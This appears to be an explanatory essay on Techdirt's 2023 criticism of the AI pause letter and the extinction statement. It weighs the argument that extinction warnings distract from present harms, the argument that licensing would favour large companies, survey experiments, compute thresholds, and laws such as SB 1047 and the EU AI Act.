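# Techdirt's response to the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

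## The two 2023 statements and what Techdirt published about them

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, two public statements put warnings about advanced artificial intelligence on front pages. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

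Techdirt, a website about technology policy, ran some of the sharper criticism of such warnings. Its founder, Mike Masnick, wrote part of it, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, wrote other articles as a guest. Both objected to the attention given to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They had different reasons, and most of what they published that year came out before the second statement.

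### The pause letter

In the first statement, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a think tank called the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, which was then about a week old. The pause was to be public and verifiable. During it, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would then check that developers followed them. If the companies did not agree quickly, the institute wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium."

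In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March after the letter, the Future of Life Institute explained that the moratorium would allow AI research in general to continue and existing products to stay on the market. When some readers asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute suggested a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which it considered a good proxy for the model's power.

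The letter also contains requests to policymakers for measures that would have lasted beyond six months. They include new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

The letter gives most of its reasons as questions. The first two are whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away all the jobs. The third is whether we should build nonhuman minds that could in time "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the fourth is whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The first two concern harms that don't require superhuman machines, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Weiss-Blatt and other critics have nevertheless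 treated it as an extinction warning, which fits the last two questions much better.

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. The text leaked onto social media before the planned release, and people added to the early list the names of some others who had not signed.

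The institute's selection of prominent signatories includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. It does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, three of the companies a pause would have affected most directly. A year later the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the total had passed 30,000 signatures and that the AI companies had not paused but had, if anything, sped up.

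### The extinction statement

The statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, is one sentence long. As printed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then names pandemics and nuclear war as risks on the same scale. It proposes no measure, deadline or agency.

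This time the heads of the leading AI laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Meta's leaders did not sign. Kevin Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in his New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The list was far shorter than the pause letter's, but the center had confirmed each name by email or in person. Bengio, Russell and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Barto signed both documents.

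Hendrycks kept the sentence short on purpose, telling the New York Times that he had not wanted to push a "menu of 30 potential interventions". *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, repeats the remark with a blunter explanation, that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* repeated Hendrycks's description of the statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He considered it a misconception that only "a handful of doomers" had such worries.

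The two lists of signatories probably differ partly because a company that followed the pause letter would have had to stop work, while the extinction statement didn't commit chief executives to any particular action.

### What a signature meant

Signatories of both documents disagreed with parts of what they had signed. The Future of Life Institute openly acknowledged that some signatories of its letter had hedged after publication, and said it did not expect full agreement on questions this difficult.

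On 1 June, two days after the extinction statement appeared, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it without believing that AI threatens human extinction. He had read the one-sentence statement as a comparison that grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He thought that asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics set a very low bar. The headlines surprised him. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

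Schneier had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, but denied that there was such a risk. His post does not establish how many others read the statement his way. He did agree with three of its academic critics, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was still some way off. Supporters of the statement therefore cannot assume that every signatory believed AI threatened extinction, nor can critics treat the signatories as a single movement.

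### The two authors

In both of his 2023 articles, Masnick draws on older arguments about regulating technology companies, using Facebook as his example. After the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, politicians called for regulation and Facebook's chief executive said he was open to it. Masnick objects that many of the proposals would have given the large companies more control over people's data.

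Weiss-Blatt studies how journalists cover technology. She is a former visiting research fellow at the University of Southern California, writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, and has published a book on the "techlash", the public backlash against large technology companies. Her framework is the "technopanic", which *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) defines as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to the arrival or use of a technology. She has continued to write about the subject on Techdirt. In April 2026, in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), she accused a new documentary of giving baseless claims the same weight as well-founded ones.

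Weiss-Blatt had formed her view of AI coverage before either statement appeared. In November 2022 she wrote on Techdirt about AI image generators with some enthusiasm, and asked for guardrails against deepfakes and sexual abuse imagery. On 1 March 2023, three weeks before the pause letter, she sorted recent headlines into ten "frames" that media scholars had identified in earlier coverage of AI. The frames range from the utopian "Gate to Heaven" to "Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box", where AI threatens humanity. She told readers that the panic had not yet peaked.

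### The articles in order

The first Techdirt item from the weeks around the pause letter is a podcast episode, Techdirt's *Sci-Fi & Silicon Valley*, with the writers Annalee Newitz and Charlie Jane Anders as guests. They discussed how science fiction has influenced the technology industry, and also the belief that AI might destroy the world. The directory entry, Metacast's *Sci-Fi & Silicon Valley* (2023), dates the episode to 28 March, six days after the date on the pause letter but a day before Fortune reported on it. Masnick later recalled that the subject became a front-page story only days after the conversation. The episode is better read as background than as a reply to the letter.

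Masnick replied on 11 April in Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*. He was glad that developers were thinking about consequences at all, but asked why they said so little about the damage algorithms were already doing. He quoted at length from researchers who had criticised the pause letter on similar grounds.

Three days later, on 14 April, Weiss-Blatt published *The AI Doomers' Playbook* in Techdirt. It is a set of hostile portraits, mainly of Altman, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had called in *TIME* for an international halt to large-scale AI training. In a shorter passage, she says the pause letter had neither a clear argument nor an analysis of trade-offs.

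She also defined "AI doomer", her disparaging term for people who warn of extinction. She listed six criteria, among them inventing scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity and offering no evidence for them, and took a seventh from the policy analyst Adam Thierer. Harris and Yudkowsky met all seven, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not, even though he had signed the pause letter. He had asked on Twitter whether the label covered someone who doubted that robots would take over the world but feared that a glut of misinformation would undermine democracy, and Weiss-Blatt said it did not.

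Her article of 26 April instead criticized *The AI Dilemma*, a recorded talk that Harris had shared on YouTube on 13 April. In the talk, Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin, who had both signed the pause letter, cited a survey of AI researchers on the probability of human extinction. Weiss-Blatt disputed both the survey and their use of it.

On 16 May, Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the United States needed a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, as Wheeler (2023), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, recounted. Masnick responded in Techdirt with *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*. A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Masnick mentions "last week's testimony", which places the article in the week of 22 May, and repeats a point from his April article that he says he made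 "last month". The extinction statement came out on 30 May, so he cannot have written the moat article as a response to it, though the article is sometimes useful against the statement because Altman signed it.

There is no known Techdirt article from May or June 2023 devoted to the extinction statement. Weiss-Blatt published nothing on the site between 26 April and 22 December, when her review of the year, *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, appeared. It discusses both statements, the organisations behind them and the press coverage they received.

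In that review, Weiss-Blatt acknowledges that many signers of the pause letter did not believe AI posed an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. She summarises the extinction statement as a claim that AI is "as risky as pandemics and nuclear war", close to how Schneier had understood it. The statement itself ranks priorities and contains no estimate of the risk's size.

### Where Masnick and Weiss-Blatt differ

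Masnick and Weiss-Blatt agree on a good deal. Masnick does not believe in the catastrophe. In April he doubted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips had any relevance to the real world, and in May he wrote of "fanciful stories". Weiss-Blatt names deepfakes, bias, cybersecurity and a lack of transparency as problems that deserve attention.

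They disagree about whether the warnings have any value. Masnick considers the worriers an improvement on the years when Silicon Valley's motto was "move fast and break things" and few people there wanted to think through the consequences. He objects to how much the worriers leave out and to who would gain from the remedies they propose. He does not rule out regulation, and he says in the moat article that he is not arguing for "no rules at all".

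Weiss-Blatt makes no such allowance. In her April articles, she calls the dangers "imaginary threats" and "irrational fears", compares the people who spread them to a doomsday cult, and says some of them make a living from it. She and Masnick differ most clearly on Altman. Masnick called him "very smart and very thoughtful" and wondered whether he understood the policy implications of his own proposal. Weiss-Blatt had already described his talk of danger as part of OpenAI's marketing strategy.

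## The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms

In his Techdirt article of 11 April 2023, Masnick wrote that the talk of AI destroying the world "seems like a distraction", a point he credited to his podcast guests, Newitz and Anders. He made the case in a few sentences and left part of it unstated. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Opaque algorithms already do damage. Masnick's examples are software that lengthens criminal sentences on the basis of unknown inputs, and software that decides who has a good social credit score in some countries.
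2. The people who warn of extinction show little interest in fixing such problems.
3. Attention is limited, so what one danger gains another loses.
4. The warnings therefore draw attention away from damage that is happening now.

Masnick's conclusion depends on attention being limited, which he never argues. He must also assume that extinction deserves less attention than sentencing software does. Someone who thought extinction likely could agree that attention is scarce and conclude that the worry about sentencing software was the distraction. Masnick's doubts about the catastrophe, such as his dismissal of the paperclip scenario, therefore matter to this argument too.

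The charge of distraction can be a claim about motives, that the people who warn of extinction don't care about present harms or want everyone to look elsewhere. It can also be a claim about the public, that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or fraud, or about legislators, that they spend their time and money on remote dangers and neglect existing ones. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A cynical warning, for example, could fail to influence anyone. Critics often make the claims together. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype" and that such talk distracted both the public and regulators.

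### The critics Masnick quoted

Masnick's longest quotation comes from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. They were unhappy that the pause letter had cited their paper. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The four published a formal reply on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

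DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. It blamed longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. It also said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. That goes a little too far, since the watermarks it endorsed are a response to synthetic media. The accompanying summary asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

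Masnick also quoted Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, from Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. She called the letter "essentially misdirection" and proposed more transparency about training data, or laws on where and when companies may use language models. In May she also objected to the extinction statement, in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, contrasting pandemics and climate change, which are harming millions of people now, with the "very hypothetical" destruction of humanity by AI. The statement mentions nuclear war rather than climate change, and nuclear war fits her contrast less well because governments try to prevent it even though it isn't happening now.

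The third critic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, granted that the letter's questions were "valid long-term concerns" but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. He and Sayash Kapoor made the case in detail in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the letter that misinformation, the effect on jobs and safety were three of AI's main risks. In each case, they argued, the letter had picked a futuristic version of a problem that was already hurting people:

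- The letter feared floods of machine-made propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor worried about people who trust a chatbot's mistakes, and cited the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted by an automated tool.
- The letter feared the loss of all jobs. They pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT.
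- The letter feared the loss of control over civilisation. They feared hackers, who could already make chatbots leak confidential details and might soon turn AI assistants against their users.

They also argue that if people believe language models are extraordinarily dangerous, companies have a good excuse to keep the models closed, which makes it harder for outside researchers to study their faults. That could happen even if nobody stopped caring about present harms.

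Narayanan and Kapoor wanted product safety and consumer protection rules for AI, and suggested taxing AI companies to pay for the arts. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training* that the letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Most of these critics wanted more regulation of AI companies. Masnick is wary of this because he expects rules written in response to a scare to give the largest firms control, as he thinks happened with Facebook and privacy. The critics he cites support his complaint about the letter but may not agree with him on what to do next, and he does not say in the article whether he would support the rules they wanted.

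### Whether the people who warn ignore present harms

Masnick wrote that "none of the doom and gloomers" seemed very interested in problems with opaque algorithms. This is not true of everyone who signed the pause letter. The letter raises concerns about propaganda and jobs, and Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that many people signed it because of dangers other than extinction.

Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, answered this charge when he released it. He listed systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as important and urgent risks, and said that societies can manage several risks at once, saying "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" Popular Science also quoted him as calling it reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published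 a letter asking for three US policies to address current and future harms. Its title, listed on the institute's *FLI Open Letters* page, includes "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". The letter came half a year after Masnick's article, so he could not have taken it into account.

However, naming a problem is easier than working on it, and "yes/and" describes what societies could do, which may not be what they are doing. Neither of the spring statements mentions sentencing software or other automated decisions about individuals, the kind of harm Masnick had in mind. His premise holds up better as a criticism of those two documents than of the people who signed them.

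Narayanan's charge of strategic diversion is harder to establish because it requires evidence of intent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, notes that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. A company trying to hide those harms behind talk of extinction would presumably say less about them. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors blamed longtermism, which is a different explanation because a sincere longtermist may neglect the present without intending to deceive anyone.

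### What happens to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested the claim that extinction warnings distract the public from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

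Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the difference for each rating, first in the study that introduced the measure and then in the third and largest study, with 4,800 participants.

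| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, only the +0.18 remained statistically significant. It is evidence against distraction, since people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The −0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the third study did not reproduce it. Participants had evidently taken in the extinction headlines, because reading them made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate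 harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a person who reads about extinction stops worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence about Masnick's missing premise. Participants could give every danger on the list a high score, but a person with twenty minutes to read the news has to choose among them. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with a year of coverage. By 2024 many people in the control group had probably already heard that AI might end the world, so the experiments could only measure the effect of hearing it again.

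In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but a survey of individual opinions cannot prove that.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) later addressed the question indirectly, by testing which messages about AI would get the public involved in its governance. They concluded that communication centred on existential risk had not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble imagining exponential growth. Concern rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction does not compete well for the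 public's attention, but they did not measure whether one worry displaces another. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still describes the distraction claim as contested. It accepts the Zurich result for individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Legislators and newsrooms

The premise that attention is limited is more plausible for institutions than for survey participants, since a committee has a fixed number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. Institutions are also where several of Masnick's fellow critics saw the damage. In an essay for Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accused corporate laboratories of producing research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A 2023 editorial in Nature, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop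 talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete and investors to spend, and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

Governments certainly heard the extinction warnings. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the May statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the Nature editorial, notes that the subject had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But this doesn't tell us whether governments gave less attention to present harms as a result. Finding out would require comparing hearings, bills and enforcement budgets before and after the spring of 2023, and then separating the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT,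 which had made every kind of AI risk more topical. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* raises the same difficulty about the claim that extinction talk brought in hype and investment, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

A House of Lords committee sided with the critics, calling the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but it listed cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term risks. Its members had clearly heard the extinction warnings and still considered these other harms, although one committee can't speak for a government.

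Extinction warnings might also help address present harms. When Narayanan posted his criticism on Mastodon as randomwalker, someone who had worked on regulating these technologies replied that critics should use the letter's momentum to steer policymakers in a better direction. On this view, frightened legislators are more open to ordinary safeguards. Nobody has measured this effect either, and it could well vary by country.

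### How distant the feared future is

The headline of Masnick's article places the danger "In The Distant Future". A reader objected in the Techdirt comments that the people Masnick was criticising thought AI might become very powerful within a few years, and wanted to organise in time to prevent a disaster in ten or twenty years. "That's not longterm," the reader wrote, and added that harm now and an existential threat soon could both be real.

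By late 2026 some forecasters expected the critical developments much sooner than that. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that believes companies are not on course to make such systems safe, and they called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

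Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%. They then extended several trends, most of which reached the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

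The forecast has weaknesses, some of which the forecasters point out. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the main conclusions. One of the trends relies on what AI developers' staff say about their own productivity, which may be too optimistic. The group's dates also change a good deal. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for a lesser milestone, fully automated programming, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. All of these predictions are about what AI will be able to do, and it is a further claim that people will lose control of it or die.

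Even so, "distant" no longer fairly describes what these people fear, and the reader's objection suggests it was doubtful even in 2023. Because it is now hard to argue that the catastrophe is far off, a critic who wants to put present harms first has to argue that it is improbable.

### Karl Bode's version in 2026

The distraction argument returned in September 2026, after extinction warnings from Anthropic researchers received heavy news coverage. Karl Bode, a technology journalist who has also written for Techdirt, responded on 14 September with *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, an essay on his own site, The Fine Print. In the essay, which links to a Techdirt article, Bode (2026) called the coverage "a misdirection overshadowing a much deadlier reality". The reality he meant was that American regulators no longer function.

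Bode writes about newer harms than Masnick does: companies using automation to deny people health care and to weaken organised labour. Unlike Masnick, he mostly blames the press, which he says chased advertising revenue and left words like "corruption" and "deregulation" out of its reports. His evidence is screenshots of headlines and his own impression of the coverage. A count of articles could test that impression, but the Zurich experiments can't, because they studied readers, not editors.

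On regulation, Bode is closer to "Stochastic Parrots" than to Masnick, who worried about what new rules might do. Bode is troubled by the lack of working regulators. He also concedes more danger than his title suggests. He expects criminals and other bad actors to misuse AI, perhaps to develop biological weapons or take down an energy grid, and he thinks the fear about automated hacking is largely genuine. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure among the things people mean by "doom", so some of what Bode considers a real threat is part of the subject he wants the press to drop.

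## The argument that extinction warnings lead to rules that favour large companies

Masnick also worried about who would gain if frightened legislators wrote the rules. In his moat article for Techdirt, he argued that established companies often welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals with "impossible to meet compliance costs".

His argument starts with people who fear that powerful AI could kill everyone and so ask governments for strong controls. The control under discussion in May 2023 was licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. Developers would have to pay for lawyers, tests and audits, and much of that cost is the same for a company of any size. A $1 million audit would hardly matter to a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it would use up half the budget of a startup with $2 million. Volunteers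 working on an open-source model might have no budget at all. Some smaller developers would give up, leaving the large companies with fewer competitors.

*Altman's Moat*, an essay on the same testimony, connects this to regulatory capture, in which a regulator advances the interests of the companies it should oversee. The essay adds that such a moat slows competitors but cannot keep all of them out.

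The premise about costs is common. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) also argues that large companies can absorb the costs of audits, reporting duties and licences far more easily than startups. But the argument works only if legislators apply the rules to startups, because a licence that only the largest developers need imposes no direct costs on anyone else.

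### Altman, the Google memo and Facebook

Masnick read Altman's request for a licensing agency as a call for a moat against "open source upstarts". He quoted Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who said that requiring a licence to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Masnick did not mention that Altman had told the same hearing that new laws should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers. However, that assurance depended on which models counted as "powerful", and Altman had not defined the term.

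Masnick's evidence for a motive was a leaked memo from early April 2023, in which Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat and that open-source developers were "lapping us". A company without a competitive advantage has more reason to want rules that give it one. However, the memo is one Google engineer's opinion and is no evidence of what Altman thought. The developers Sernau admired were also building on LLaMA, a leaked model that Meta had paid to train, so they were less independent of the large companies than the word "upstarts" suggests. In a legal analysis of open-source AI, David Atkinson (2025) rejects the broader claim that it disrupts dominant companies and argues that it can reinforce their power.

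The third piece of evidence is Facebook's openness to regulation after the Cambridge Analytica affair. Mark Zuckerberg went further in the Washington Post in 2019 and called for "a more active role for governments and regulators". Masnick wrote in his April Techdirt article that the answer was to give users control of their data, not to trust Facebook to look after it better. He expected AI rules to put a few "trustworthy" companies in charge in the same way.

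He does not name a privacy bill or show that one strengthened Facebook. The comparison is also inexact, because Facebook would have gained power by becoming the official guardian of the data, while the holder of an AI licence gains it because others can't afford one.

Companies can have other reasons for requesting regulation. Masnick mentioned that cryptocurrency companies had also requested it, and a reader replied in the comments that those companies wanted "new" rules so that they could deny having broken the old ones. The Center for AI Safety reported in a 2023 newsletter that OpenAI had sought lighter treatment in Europe by lobbying the European Union to accept that GPT-4 was not a "high-risk" system, and that regulators had agreed. This lobbying would be odd if OpenAI wanted high compliance costs, though it would make sense if the company wanted mild rules of its own choosing.

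### The EU AI Act as a cautionary tale

In her Techdirt review of the following year, *2024*, Weiss-Blatt presented the EU AI Act and a California bill, SB 1047, as cautionary tales about legislators who listen to "doomers".

She quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the European act, who said that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high". She also cites Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who reported that regulatory barriers were especially onerous for young technology companies. Draghi's remark supports Masnick's premise about costs. Her third example does not, because regulation at first kept OpenAI, a large company, from offering its video generator Sora in Europe.

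Weiss-Blatt wrote in December 2024, before the act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so she could report what people expected the rules to do but not what they had done. The extinction warnings of 2023 also cannot explain the whole act, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim, that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute successfully pushed the EU to include general-purpose AI, is closer to the mechanism Masnick described.

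### Compute thresholds and Llama 2

Several of the proposals Weiss-Blatt lists would have regulated models by training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that regulators increasingly use this figure to identify models of potential concern. It is convenient because developers can estimate it before training begins.

A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

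A token is a word or piece of a word, and the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

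According to Weiss-Blatt, the Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which would have ruled out Llama 2. Her arithmetic is right for the 70-billion-parameter version and the 13-billion-parameter version, the latter of which used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The 7-billion-parameter version used about 8.4 × 10²², just below the limit.

"Ban" is an interpretation of the center's proposal, which would have imposed a list of requirements on any "powerful AI system". Critics thought nobody could meet them after publishing a model for anyone to download. In its 2023 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, the center gave 10²³ operations as an example of one criterion for such a system. It described this as roughly the compute needed for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and expected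 to update the figure as algorithms improved. A system could also qualify by its number of parameters or its score on a test of general knowledge.

The threshold is still hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, which said that startups and open-source developers "would likely be unaffected" by licensing because current proposals covered only a handful of systems such as GPT-4. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, soon after the submission, and two of its three sizes were above the threshold.

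Other proposals set much higher thresholds. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a separate organisation, had a "low-concern" tier that initially extended to 10²⁴ operations, and Zvi reviews it in *RTFB*. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and SB 1047 started at 10²⁶.

| Proposal or law | Threshold, in operations | Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) |
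|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety submission | 10²³ | Above |
| Center for AI Policy model bill | 10²⁴ | Below |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Below |
| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Below |

A fixed threshold also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. When the Future of Life Institute proposed strict rules above 10²⁵, it said the rules would apply to fewer than ten existing systems. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* notes that no publicly known model had passed 5 × 10²⁵ by April 2024. In December 2025, Weiss-Blatt wrote that "tens of current AI models" were above 10²⁵. Masnick's argument is most plausible here, because a rule written for the largest companies can reach much smaller ones within a few years if nobody raises the limit.

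### SB 1047 and its opponents

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, targeted models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, undergo audits and accept liability for certain catastrophic harms.

Opponents made Masnick's argument in more detail. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* warned that the small board overseeing the rules would be "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture". The board could change the threshold for fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further) and so force even small teams to hire auditors. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) argued that developers would stop publishing powerful models if they were liable for major crimes that strangers committed with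 those models.

Weiss-Blatt describes a coalition of academics and startups against SB 1047, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too. If the bill would have protected these companies from competition, they still did not want it. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Meta's opposition is easy to explain, since it published its models. OpenAI's is harder to reconcile with Masnick's account, because Altman had asked for stricter regulation a year earlier.

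Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules to consider where people used a system. Masnick had feared that regulation would burden small developers too heavily, but Newsom objected that this bill left them out.

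### The rules that passed

The United States has not enacted the licensing regime that Altman requested. In 2026 the White House set up a review of advanced models before their release, but companies take part voluntarily and the scheme reportedly excludes open models, according to Techdirt. Congress was still working on drafts that summer. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

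Some official advice would even have favoured open developers. In its 2024 report on open models, the NTIA recommended audits of certain closed models, because their capabilities are a good guide to what open models will later be able to do. Such audits would impose costs on companies like OpenAI but not on their open competitors.

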